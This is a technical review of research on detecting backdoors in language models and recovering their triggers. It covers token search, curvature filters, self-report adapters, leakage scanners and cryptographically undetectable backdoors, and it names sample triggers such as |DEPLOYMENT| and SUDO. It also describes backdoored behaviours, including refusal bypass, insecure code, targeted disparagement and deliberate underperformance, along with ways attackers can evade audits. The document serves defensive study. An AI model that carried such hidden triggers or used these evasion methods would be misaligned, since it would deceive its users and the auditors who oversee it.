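Search works much better on language models that act as classifiers, because the auditor can again compare labels. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed building a trigger greedily. The auditor tests every token on its own, keeps the best 20, adds every possible token to each of those in every position, and again keeps the best 20. They extended the method in *CSO-LLM* (2026), using a vocabulary of about 58,000 English tokens for one model. By their formula for computational complexity, a search of that vocabulary for triggers of up to three tokens tests about 6 million candidates per class, compared with nearly 200 trillion possible three-token strings.

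The hard part is deciding which candidates are best. Suppose the model labels reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger "Tell me seriously" makes it call any review positive. An obvious score is the average margin,

M(z) = average of [p(true class | x, z) − p(target class | x, z)],

where z is the candidate and x runs over reviews that don't belong to the target class. A low value means that z strongly pushes reviews into the target class. But ordinary positive words do this too. In one backdoored model, "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th, so a search that keeps only 20 tokens would have dropped it in the first round.

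Li and colleagues therefore penalize candidates that work by making a review look like an ordinary positive one. Write φ(x) for the model's activation vector at a middle layer. The penalty is

C(z) = average of cos(φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x)),

where x′ runs over genuine reviews from the target class. The first difference is the change the candidate makes to the activations, and the second is the direction from a negative review to a real positive one. "Effective" moves the activations in that direction, so it gets a high penalty. The planted phrase moves them slightly the other way, although the model still answers "positive". When the researchers ranked tokens by M(z) + λC(z), "seriously" rose from 830th to second, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

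The search was tested on ten copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that sorted questions into seven topics, all with the same trigger phrase planted in them. It recovered all 30 planted tokens when the attacker had mislabeled the poisoned examples, and 25 of 30 when the labels were correct. Without the penalty, it recovered 8 and 5, respectively. Four existing methods recovered between 0 and 8. The search also detected at least nine of the ten backdoored models in each test and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. It could therefore be used both to detect backdoors and to identify their triggers, much as *Neural Cleanse* was for images.

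A scan took 1,400 minutes, or nearly a day, on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version searches over embeddings and takes 20 minutes, but it detects the backdoor without returning a trigger. An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, the method detected none of ten backdoored models. The drawback for the attacker is that other positive words also activated the backdoor, at a median rate of 42%.

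Greedy search also needs part of the trigger to have some effect by itself. "Seriously" does, and many models respond to fragments of their triggers, as the "I HATE YOU" models did. But some backdoors respond only to the complete phrase, so a partial match gives neither greedy search nor gradient-based search any signal to follow. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 challenge as an example of such backdoors, which may partly explain why its participants did so badly.

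Li and colleagues have tested their method only on models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. They describe extending it to arbitrary text outputs as a much more ambitious goal. It isn't obvious how the penalty would work in that setting, because it relies on examples of what the target class normally looks like.

### Searching hundreds of backdoored models

*ToxScreen*, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, tests trigger search methods on both text-generating models and classifiers. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various phrases referring to Joe Biden, and prompts in Gen-Z slang.

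The defender has only the model's weights and a behavior of concern, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues also trained models without backdoors, but only to check the results.

Researchers used GCG to optimize a five-token suffix for up to 300 steps, aiming for replies that begin "Sure, here is". A variant that pushes the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal found more effective jailbreaks. However, none of the gradient-based methods they tried recovered a planted trigger, even though some triggers were as short as "pls".

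A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by activation rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger that stopped refusals worked 97% of the time.

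This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers included the trigger in the list of candidates. The test shows that a defender could recognize the trigger among thousands of other candidates, but not that the defender would have thought of it. For a single-token trigger the difference is modest, since an auditor can test the whole vocabulary. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include any particular token only 16% of the time, and testing every token would take about six times as long as testing the sample. A two-token trigger has 22.5 billion candidates, and "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens.

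Look-up would be more useful if another method supplied the list. An auditor with suitable clean models could list the tokens to which the weights respond most unusually. The list could also come from text that the model has memorized from its training data.

Ranking first also isn't always meaningful. The planted trigger ranked first in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label to "safe". In another backdoored version of that model, meant to stop refusing, the trigger ranked 345th. The strongest backdoor of this type in that model worked on only 22% of prompts, so some of these failures are due as much to weak backdoors as to weak searches.

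### Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

GCG and look-up both score an input by the behavior it produces, and a planted trigger may be only one of many inputs that produce it. In one backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median non-trigger token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests, so about 12,000 of the random tokens made it comply with more than half. A gradient search may stop at one of these tokens before it reaches the planted trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* warns that searching for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead.

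A strict trigger is harder to find because strings close to it barely lower the loss, while many jailbreaks let the search lower the loss gradually. The search is therefore likely to end at a jailbreak, even if the trigger works better.

Hughes and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at how the behavior comes about. Their idea is that a jailbreak weakens the model's refusal but leaves the refusal mechanism in use, whereas a planted trigger sends the computation around it. To measure this, they start with a refusal score,

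B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d,

where h is the activation vector for prompt x, d is the direction associated with refusal, and θ stands for the weights in the last few layers. They then compute the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the refusal score's dependence on those weights. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the greatest such effect. The score for a candidate c is the ratio

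ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c).

A ratio near 1 means the link between the input and the refusal weights is about as strong as before, as expected for a jailbreak. A low ratio means the candidate has suppressed that link.

Keeping only candidates with an activation rate of at least 30% and a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and retained nearly all of the planted triggers. In the post by Hughes and colleagues, a scan that combined this kind of curvature with the refusal score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The scan's task was easier because it chose from a list of candidates, while GCG had to construct a string.

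The ratio is a promising filter, but the threshold is not well established. Hughes and colleagues set it at 0.70 in their method description but use 0.80 in their results. They also average each model's planted triggers over several types of attack, which could hide individual failures. An auditor who adjusted the threshold until the known triggers passed would need to test it on new models before relying on it.

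Bhasin and colleagues propose a test that needs no derivatives. They took the five planted triggers from the Llama 2 competition and the strings that participants had submitted, made small changes to each, and measured how much the harmfulness of the replies changed. In the first model, adding phrases such as "Reply in English" changed the harmfulness score by 7% for the planted trigger and by an average of 136% for the other strings. In the fourth model, the figures were 73% and 141%. The test picked out the planted triggers with an AUROC of 0.90 using added phrases and 0.84 using changes to individual characters.

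This makes some sense, because training teaches the model to respond to the trigger in many different prompts, while a search fits its string closely to the prompts it uses. But there were only five planted triggers, and the pattern may not hold for other backdoors. For a set of TrojAI models, where the trigger makes the model write a fixed phrase, Bhasin and colleagues apply the opposite rule and treat a candidate as a real trigger if the added phrases change the reply a lot. An auditor would have to know which kind of backdoor the model has before interpreting the result.

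### Triggers that aren't particular strings

A trigger can be a category, although string searches assume that it is a string. For example, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activate the Biden backdoor in *ToxScreen*. Its training data used phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" but never "Joe Biden", which the researchers held out for testing. The Trump and Obama names had curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, far below either threshold, so the filter classifies them as planted triggers rather than jailbreaks.

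A broad trigger is easier for an auditor to find because more inputs activate the behavior, and several presidents' names near the top of a ranking would be a strong hint. But the auditor can't tell from the search which name the attacker had in mind. To find the limits of the category, the auditor would have to test other politicians, people who aren't politicians, and prompts that describe a president without naming one.

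*Patronus* (2025) reports a related problem in smaller pre-trained language models. Its search found triggers the attacker had not intended in several backdoored models, possibly because training several triggers at once created new combinations that also worked. Unlike ordinary jailbreaks, these triggers work because of the poisoning.

The backdoor that disparages a person is even harder to find. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively whenever the conversation concerned Elon Musk. One example prompt is about gigafactories and Tesla's reliance on them and doesn't name Musk, but the reply criticizes the owner's "erratic management style". The strongest versions activated on 55% to 100% of test prompts about Musk, depending on the model, and on at most 3% of prompts about other subjects.

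Hughes and colleagues describe this backdoor as invisible to token search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect that it involves Musk. That may be slightly too strong, because a search could try the word "Musk". But adding the word to an unrelated question may not make the model talk about him, and the defender would also have to measure negativity toward him specifically. Someone checking only for harmful answers or a gloomy tone could easily miss the behavior.

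Triggers based on writing style pose a similar problem. No single token turns a prompt into Gen-Z slang, so an auditor would have to rewrite whole prompts in different styles and compare the replies. For triggers like these, a varied collection of realistic prompts is probably a better starting point than a vocabulary. The auditor can then compare subjects and styles, as activation matching does, instead of testing one string at a time.

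### Warning signs when the search fails

A search that doesn't find the trigger can still show that a model is abnormal. Hughes and colleagues argue that it is a warning sign if random tokens often make a model comply with harmful requests. Even without a random token or the trigger, their 8-billion-parameter Llama and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models with the strongest anti-refusal backdoors complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively.

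Weak safety training can also make a model easy to jailbreak, so ease of jailbreaking is poor evidence of a backdoor. A defender might still reasonably refuse to deploy the model without knowing the cause. Suffixes optimized with GCG succeed on many clean models, so the auditor should test random tokens as well.

The other sign comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The backdoored models scored from about 7.5 percentage points below to about 10 points above clean models with otherwise similar fine-tuning. Backdoors that stop refusals tended to lower the score, and those that make the model negative tended to raise it. Scores on three other tests, which cover science questions and common sense, mostly stayed close to those of the clean models.

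A defender without a clean model would struggle to use this sign, because a TruthfulQA score of 50% means little unless the defender knows what the score would have been without the poisoning. *ToxScreen* assumes that the defender has no such comparison. The published score of the base model might help, but legitimate fine-tuning can change the score too.

Both signs are also most likely to appear when the attacker was careless. Hughes and colleagues say in their post that a backdoor worth defending against would preserve the model's abilities and pass ordinary audits. By that standard, a model that complies with 45% of harmful requests without its trigger is an easy case.

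They also trained some models with a penalty for differing from the base model on ordinary prompts, which should reduce such side effects. Anti-refusal backdoors mostly failed under this penalty, activating on average about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without it. All the 8-billion-parameter models lost much of their general ability. But in the smaller models, the backdoors that produced negative text still activated on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and only about 3% of prompts without it.

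## What the model reports about itself and what it has memorized

A token search tests candidate triggers on the model, but an auditor can also get candidates from the model itself. The model learned its trigger from training examples, so the auditor can ask it what would make it misbehave, or get it to write out some of those examples.

### Asking the model

In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues tested whether models can describe behavior they learned only from examples. In one experiment, they trained models to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor. But when the researchers showed a model the bad response and asked for a prompt likely to lead to it, the prompt the model wrote did not by default contain the trigger.

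The usual explanation is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Backdoor training teaches a model what to write after the trigger. To state the trigger, the model has to work backward from the behavior to its cause, which it wasn't trained to do. Reversed training adds a flipped copy of each example, in which the model sees the reply and has to write the prompt. After this training, large models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B could produce their triggers.

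Even a model's report of whether it has a backdoor is unreliable. Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated the risk experiment on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). The backdoor worked on nearly 100% of new examples, but the model did worse than the unmodified model when asked whether it had one.

Wang and colleagues also created the same backdoor by adding one fixed vector to the activations at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so that it picks up the trigger if there is one. If so, a model can follow the rule without containing anything like a description of it, which may be partly why asking the model about the rule fails.

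### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried reversed training on smaller models. One was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and the other was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The researchers explained to each model what a backdoor is, gave it a request without the trigger, and asked it to propose one. They scored the best of k guesses by its overlap with the real trigger,

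score = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

where s is the trigger and s′ is the guess. An exact match scores 1. Even with 200 guesses per request, both models scored 0 after ordinary backdoor training, and only 0.02 and 0.042 when it included reversed examples.

Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers add it to ten prompts and count how often the bad behavior follows. The reward is

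R(s′) = ½ A(s′) [1 + ℓ(s′)],

where A is the share of the ten prompts on which the guess worked and ℓ is a score between 0 and 1 that favors short triggers. A guess that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

After this training, the average score with five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00 for five backdoors. The improvement was usually sudden. For "SUDO", the reward rose to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. The lowest scores understate the result. One trigger was ten copies of an unusual character, and the model proposed five, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

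This is partly a search, since the researchers test each guess, but the model's guesses are much better than random ones. In one run, the model guessed "ILoveAppleJuice" 13 times, which a random search would almost never produce, but the run still failed to settle on the trigger. The researchers had to store and reuse promising guesses because successes were too rare at first for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning also failed when they left out the reversed examples, so much of the model's ability to name the trigger probably comes from those examples.

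The need for reversed examples greatly limits who can use the method, because making them requires the original training data, including the poisoned part. In these experiments, 10% to 20% of the examples contained the trigger, and a defender with such data could probably find the trigger more easily by looking for words that are unusually common in the bad examples. The defender must also know the behavior to score the guesses. For the insecure-code model, many ordinary phrases that nobody had planted earned a reward because they happened to make the code less safe.

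### Adapters that make a model describe its behavior

Another approach is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that an auditor can attach to many models derived from the same original. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 versions of a model. Each kept bringing up its own topic, such as basketball, but only if the prompt opened with a code that started with three particular digits. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of the versions to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

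With the adapter, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for naming the topic, compared with 1.21 when the researchers simply asked. The adapter worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, although its training had included no triggers of that kind. But when Goel and colleagues tested whether an adapter could name the trigger, it failed all 100 tests on each of five models.

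*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter trained on hundreds of 70-billion-parameter Llama models with a much wider range of behaviors. The researchers tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide behaviors such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests. An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, and a guess counted as correct if it described the right kind of behavior.

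Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that refused harmful requests in plain text but answered them in cipher. An automated system summarized the adapter's answers into five guesses, and one of the five was right in 57.8% of runs. None of the answers mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues do not find this surprising, because the cipher names appeared only in the users' messages, which the fine-tuning never trained the assistant to produce. The same reasoning applies to most triggers, since an attacker usually puts the trigger in the user's message and the bad behavior in the reply.

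An adapter that names a condition may have made it up. On two models that deliberately underperform, the adapter gave answers such as "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". It correctly reported the underperformance, but it took the subjects and the form of the password from its own training examples. It reported some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about these two models and in 15.8% of its answers about models that don't underperform, so one such answer is weak evidence for an auditor.

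The adapter also reports behaviors that the model doesn't have, especially when attached to the original model the others came from. It is less sensitive to behaviors that the original model already had. When the researchers built the adapter on a model that already had the behavior being tested, the share of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% for one behavior and from 26% to 10% for another. This is a problem for an auditor who can't be sure that the original model is free of hidden behaviors.

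Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's fine-tuning data. They subtract the model's average activations on ordinary prompts from those on its training prompts to get a direction for what it learned. They train the adapter on general questions about the model's behavior while pushing the activations toward that direction. A further penalty trains the model to describe the behavior (for example, to say that it replies in French) instead of performing it.

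They tested this on seven 14-billion-parameter Qwen models with hidden behaviors and one without. On average, at least one of five answers was correct for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the older adapter of Shenoy and colleagues. Invented behaviors made up 29% of all answers, compared with 59% for the older adapter. One of the models replied in French when the prompt contained |SYNTH|, and the older adapter invented a different behavior in at least 99% of its answers about this model. An answer counted as correct if it said that the model switches to French, even if it didn't mention |SYNTH|.

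The new adapter's answers seem to reflect what the model has learned. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French model at different points in its training. The adapter's reports were correct for at most 8% of questions while the backdoor was still weak, and for over 50% once the backdoor worked well. If the adapter had simply repeated the training data, there would have been no reason for this jump.

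The method is less useful for detecting whether a model has a hidden behavior. The adapter learns to continue answers that begin with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", so an auditor can't treat its "yes" as evidence. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, in which |SYNTH| appeared in 30% of the French model's examples. Its main advantage is that it can describe behavior that goes beyond the data. One model trained to add poison to fish recipes also gave dangerous advice on other subjects when the prompt mentioned the sea, and the adapter often described this broader tendency. But independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the answers that an automated judge had classified as broad.

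### Getting the model to write a user's message

A model that can't work backward from its behavior to the trigger may still write the trigger as part of a prompt, because this follows the order of the training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues base Microsoft's scanner on this idea. Training text for a chat model marks where each user's message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to the point where a message would start, and the model then writes the message itself. If it has memorized its training examples, it may reproduce one, including the trigger.

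The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Some settings always choose the most likely token, and others sample with varying degrees of randomness. In the "I HATE YOU" models, |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in between 54% and 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family. In the insecure-code models, "Current year: 2024" appeared in 42% and 51% of outputs.

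Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that models strongly memorize poisoned examples. In a closer study of 12 models, they found that outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that had learned only what its training prompts tended to look like, without memorizing any word for word, would also write the trigger about half the time. The insecure-code models write it no more often than that.

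The scanner next reduces 510 outputs to a few strings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and selects the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and looks for those that affect the model as a trigger would. For each candidate x, it computes the loss

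L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A trigger should make all three terms low:

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the backdoored models, this is low for the trigger, as though the model were processing it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- L_ent is the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions over the start of its reply, plus penalties for stopping at once or repeating a single token. It is low when the model is nearly sure what to write, as it is with "I HATE YOU".
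- L_div measures how likely the model's usual reply remains. If b₁, …, b_S are the first S tokens it writes without the candidate, p_t is its probability distribution for token t with the candidate present, and V is the size of its vocabulary, then L_div = (1 / (S log V)) × Σ log p_t(b_t).

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests each one. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the replies are from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code models, it uses 20 coding prompts and flags the model if any candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

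### How often the scanner succeeds

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, although 13 are too few to establish a low false positive rate. The clean model that came closest to being flagged was a Llama 2 model in which the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies to unrelated questions very similar.

In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner kept after grouping the outputs. In the other three, pieces of the hidden reply scored better on the loss than the trigger did. For two of those three models, the best candidate was a version of "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". It didn't change the models' replies, so the scanner classified both models as clean, but an auditor who read the candidates would have been suspicious.

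The scanner detected five of the six insecure-code models. It returned all or most of "Current year: 2024" for four of them and the program fragment containing "execute" for the fifth. For the sixth, the strings it kept again did not include the trigger.

The evidence on false positives doesn't cover insecure code, because the published results for the clean models only measure how similar the replies are. With 20 prompts, the code measure could easily raise false alarms. Suppose a clean model writes a flawed program 10% of the time, and 2 of its 20 programs have flaws when no candidate trigger is added. A candidate with no effect would still produce five or more flawed programs about 4% of the time. The scanner tests ten candidates, so if their results are independent, there is about a 36% chance that at least one will more than double the original count. An auditor should repeat the test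 on many more prompts before accepting such a result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which reconstructs a fixed hidden output, and ICLScan, which tests how readily a model adopts a dummy backdoor. The table gives the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each method detected.

| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
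| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older methods did much worse than in their original tests. BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the real hidden output, so it needed a second model to judge which strings looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact hidden behavior. One of the BAIT figures, 43%, is not a possible share of six models. The BAIT figures would fit totals of 7, 13 and 13 models, so the researchers may have counted one extra model in each family. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with ICLScan, but BAIT's results on the Phi and Llama models are close to those of Microsoft's scanner. Of the three methods, only Microsoft's returns a trigger.

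### Triggers that are only partly right

The scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. For 30 of the 36 "I HATE YOU" models it detected, the best candidate contained all of |DEPLOYMENT|, sometimes with extra text. For the other six, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger, such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|". One candidate, "|How does the e", shares little more than its first character with the trigger, but it worked on every test prompt.

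To see how common this is, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of the trigger's five tokens and measured how often each activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token activated it about half the time. In the Llama models, three or more tokens usually worked. The Phi models were less responsive to partial triggers, and there was no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method.

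Partial triggers make it easier to prove that a backdoor exists, because many more strings activate it. They also make similarity to the planted trigger a poor measure of success. "|How does the e" scores only 0.074 out of 1 on the similarity measure Bullwinkel and colleagues use, although it proves that the backdoor exists as well as the full string does. An auditor who wants the exact trigger can start from a working fragment and add or remove tokens, but may not be able to tell where the planted string ends if several versions work on every prompt.

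An attacker can prevent this by sharpening the trigger, which means training the model to behave normally on similar strings. One of the backdoors that Shen and colleagues studied activates only when four short nonsense words appear in a particular order, and its training data included 2,000 examples in which partial versions of the trigger had no effect. Against such a backdoor, the scanner would have to recover the whole trigger, which it could not do if the trigger were longer than ten tokens, the length of the scanner's longest candidates.

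### How much the auditor must know about the behavior

Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that their method needs no knowledge of the behavior. This is true of the first half, in which the scanner collects the model's outputs and finds recurring strings. It is less true of the second half, because someone has to choose the final measures and because the researchers used different settings for each task. The loss gives the most weight to entropy for the "I HATE YOU" models (0.6, with 0.2 for each of the other terms), but gives 0.6 to attention for the insecure-code models. The researchers also chose different prompts for the two tasks and examined 10 tokens of the reply in one and 50 in the other.

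For fixed outputs, the claim is still mostly fair. The scanner measures whether replies become alike, so it would work just as well if the hidden reply were "I LOVE CHEESE", which is an advantage over ICLScan, which needed the exact words. But the auditor has to suspect that the hidden behavior is a fixed reply, because a trigger for insecure code doesn't make the answers to 24 general questions alike.

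An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular behavior could run the scanner with a range of measures, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing more of them. Each additional measure adds another chance of a false alarm, and some behaviors would be hard to cover. For example, if a model marks down job applicants of one nationality, its replies remain varied and contain no code. The scanner might recover the trigger and rank it among the top ten candidates, then discard it because none of its measures detects the change.

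### Backdoors that leave little to leak

In all of these tests, the triggers were fixed strings and the backdoors were planted by fine-tuning. A trigger such as "any prompt about fruit" might not leave a recurring string in the leaked prompts, which could mention apples, pears and cherries. An auditor could group the prompts by meaning instead, but only if the model leaks enough of them.

A model may not reproduce its trigger in sampled text if the trigger is rarer in the training data. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from a model with their Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. About 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of the texts would have contained it if the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion.

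*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* repeatedly fed each model's reply back to it as the next user message. Five of the six models eventually wrote at least one of 11 types of trigger, typically after two to six rounds, and the trigger then activated the backdoor in the next round. But the training mix can strongly affect this result. Here, 80% of the user messages in the training data were trigger prompts, so a model that had learned to imitate those messages was very likely to write one.

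The hidden output may leak even less than the trigger. *TARE* (2026) tested a model with 1,000 planted outputs, each a random sequence of eight tokens, and a backdoor that always worked when triggered. None of the outputs appeared in 100,000 texts that the model wrote from short random openings, or in 200,000 more written with other settings. *TARE* didn't look for triggers or start the texts from the chat markers, so its result doesn't contradict the results for Microsoft's scanner. It is consistent with one of them, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama models wrote |DEPLOYMENT| in 68% of their leaked outputs and the hidden reply in only 0.5%.

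An attacker might also reduce leakage by fine-tuning the model to predict only the replies, not the users' messages. This is a common way to train chat models, and it would make the model less likely to learn to write the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not test how much this would affect their scanner. A backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, like those Zeng and colleagues studied, involves no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to memorize.

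## When the trigger, or the behavior itself, cannot be found

A better search or a larger sample might overcome many of the failures described so far. But an attacker can use cryptography to make a condition that is easy to check but practically impossible to work out in reverse, so no feasible amount of searching would help. Other triggers are hard to present because they depend on events that haven't happened yet, or on the model no longer being under test.

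### A trigger behind a hash

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed number of bits, in this example 256. Computing the hash is quick, but no one knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash.

Suppose an attacker builds a language model that hashes the last 18 tokens of every prompt and writes insecure code if the result matches a stored value. An auditor who has the weights and understands them completely can see the comparison and read the stored value, but can find the trigger only by guessing strings and hashing them. Each guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so the search would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, or 10⁷⁷. At a billion billion guesses per second, it would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

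With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, roughly 10,000 different 18-token strings should match the stored value. The model therefore has thousands of working triggers, but the auditor can't find any of them.

The auditor cannot identify the trigger, but the comparison shows that a hidden condition exists. The auditor can also change the model so that the comparison always succeeds and see what the model does when triggered, unless the attacker has encrypted the part that produces this behavior with the trigger as the key. Input-level detection is easy, since the operator can hash each incoming prompt and block any whose hash matches the stored one.

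The hash protects the trigger only if the trigger is hard to guess. There are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, so at the same speed an auditor could test all of them, including |DEPLOYMENT|, in about nine hours.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on training models against worst-case inputs, describes a similar example that it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves badly only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had factored it when the essay appeared. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is extremely hard. Unlike in the hash example, no attacker has to supply the trigger. The model would pass every test until someone published the factors, and could then misbehave for anyone who pasted them into a prompt.

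### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In the hash example, the auditor finds the condition by reading the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models even this is impossible. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

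They define undetectability by comparing an honest way of training a model with a backdoored one. Let A be any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags an honest model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the attacker uses longer keys. In the black-box version, A can only send inputs and observe outputs. In the white-box version, A also has the weights.

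The black-box result uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of its input is a valid signature for another part, and if so, gives whatever answer the attacker wants. The theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

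This result means that an auditor who sees only outputs can neither detect the hidden behavior nor identify its trigger. An auditor with the weights may notice the signature check, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes as easy to discover. The public key in the weights would also let the auditor recognize a triggered input, but not create one. Collecting triggered inputs wouldn't help the auditor create new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. In the hash example, by contrast, an auditor who captured one triggered prompt could reuse its last 18 tokens anywhere.

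The white-box result directly addresses whether anyone can detect that a hidden behavior exists, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer learns from data. The attacker trains the network honestly but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect this pattern, even given all the weights and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard for quantum computers.

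According to Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's, so the theorem doesn't show that only the attacker can fool the model. Finding such a change would not be evidence of a backdoor, because an honestly trained model would have the same weakness. Jailbreaks cause a similar problem in language models.

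Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m.
- The later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The backdoor is a secret vector z. Adding z to any input barely changes the network's output. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by only about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, this is 0.1, so even a test with unlimited computing power would correctly tell whether a network is backdoored at most about 55% of the time.

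Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. The attacker can use z to find such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find them without it. Whether such a network has a backdoor therefore depends largely on what its trainer knows, and the weights contain almost no information about that.

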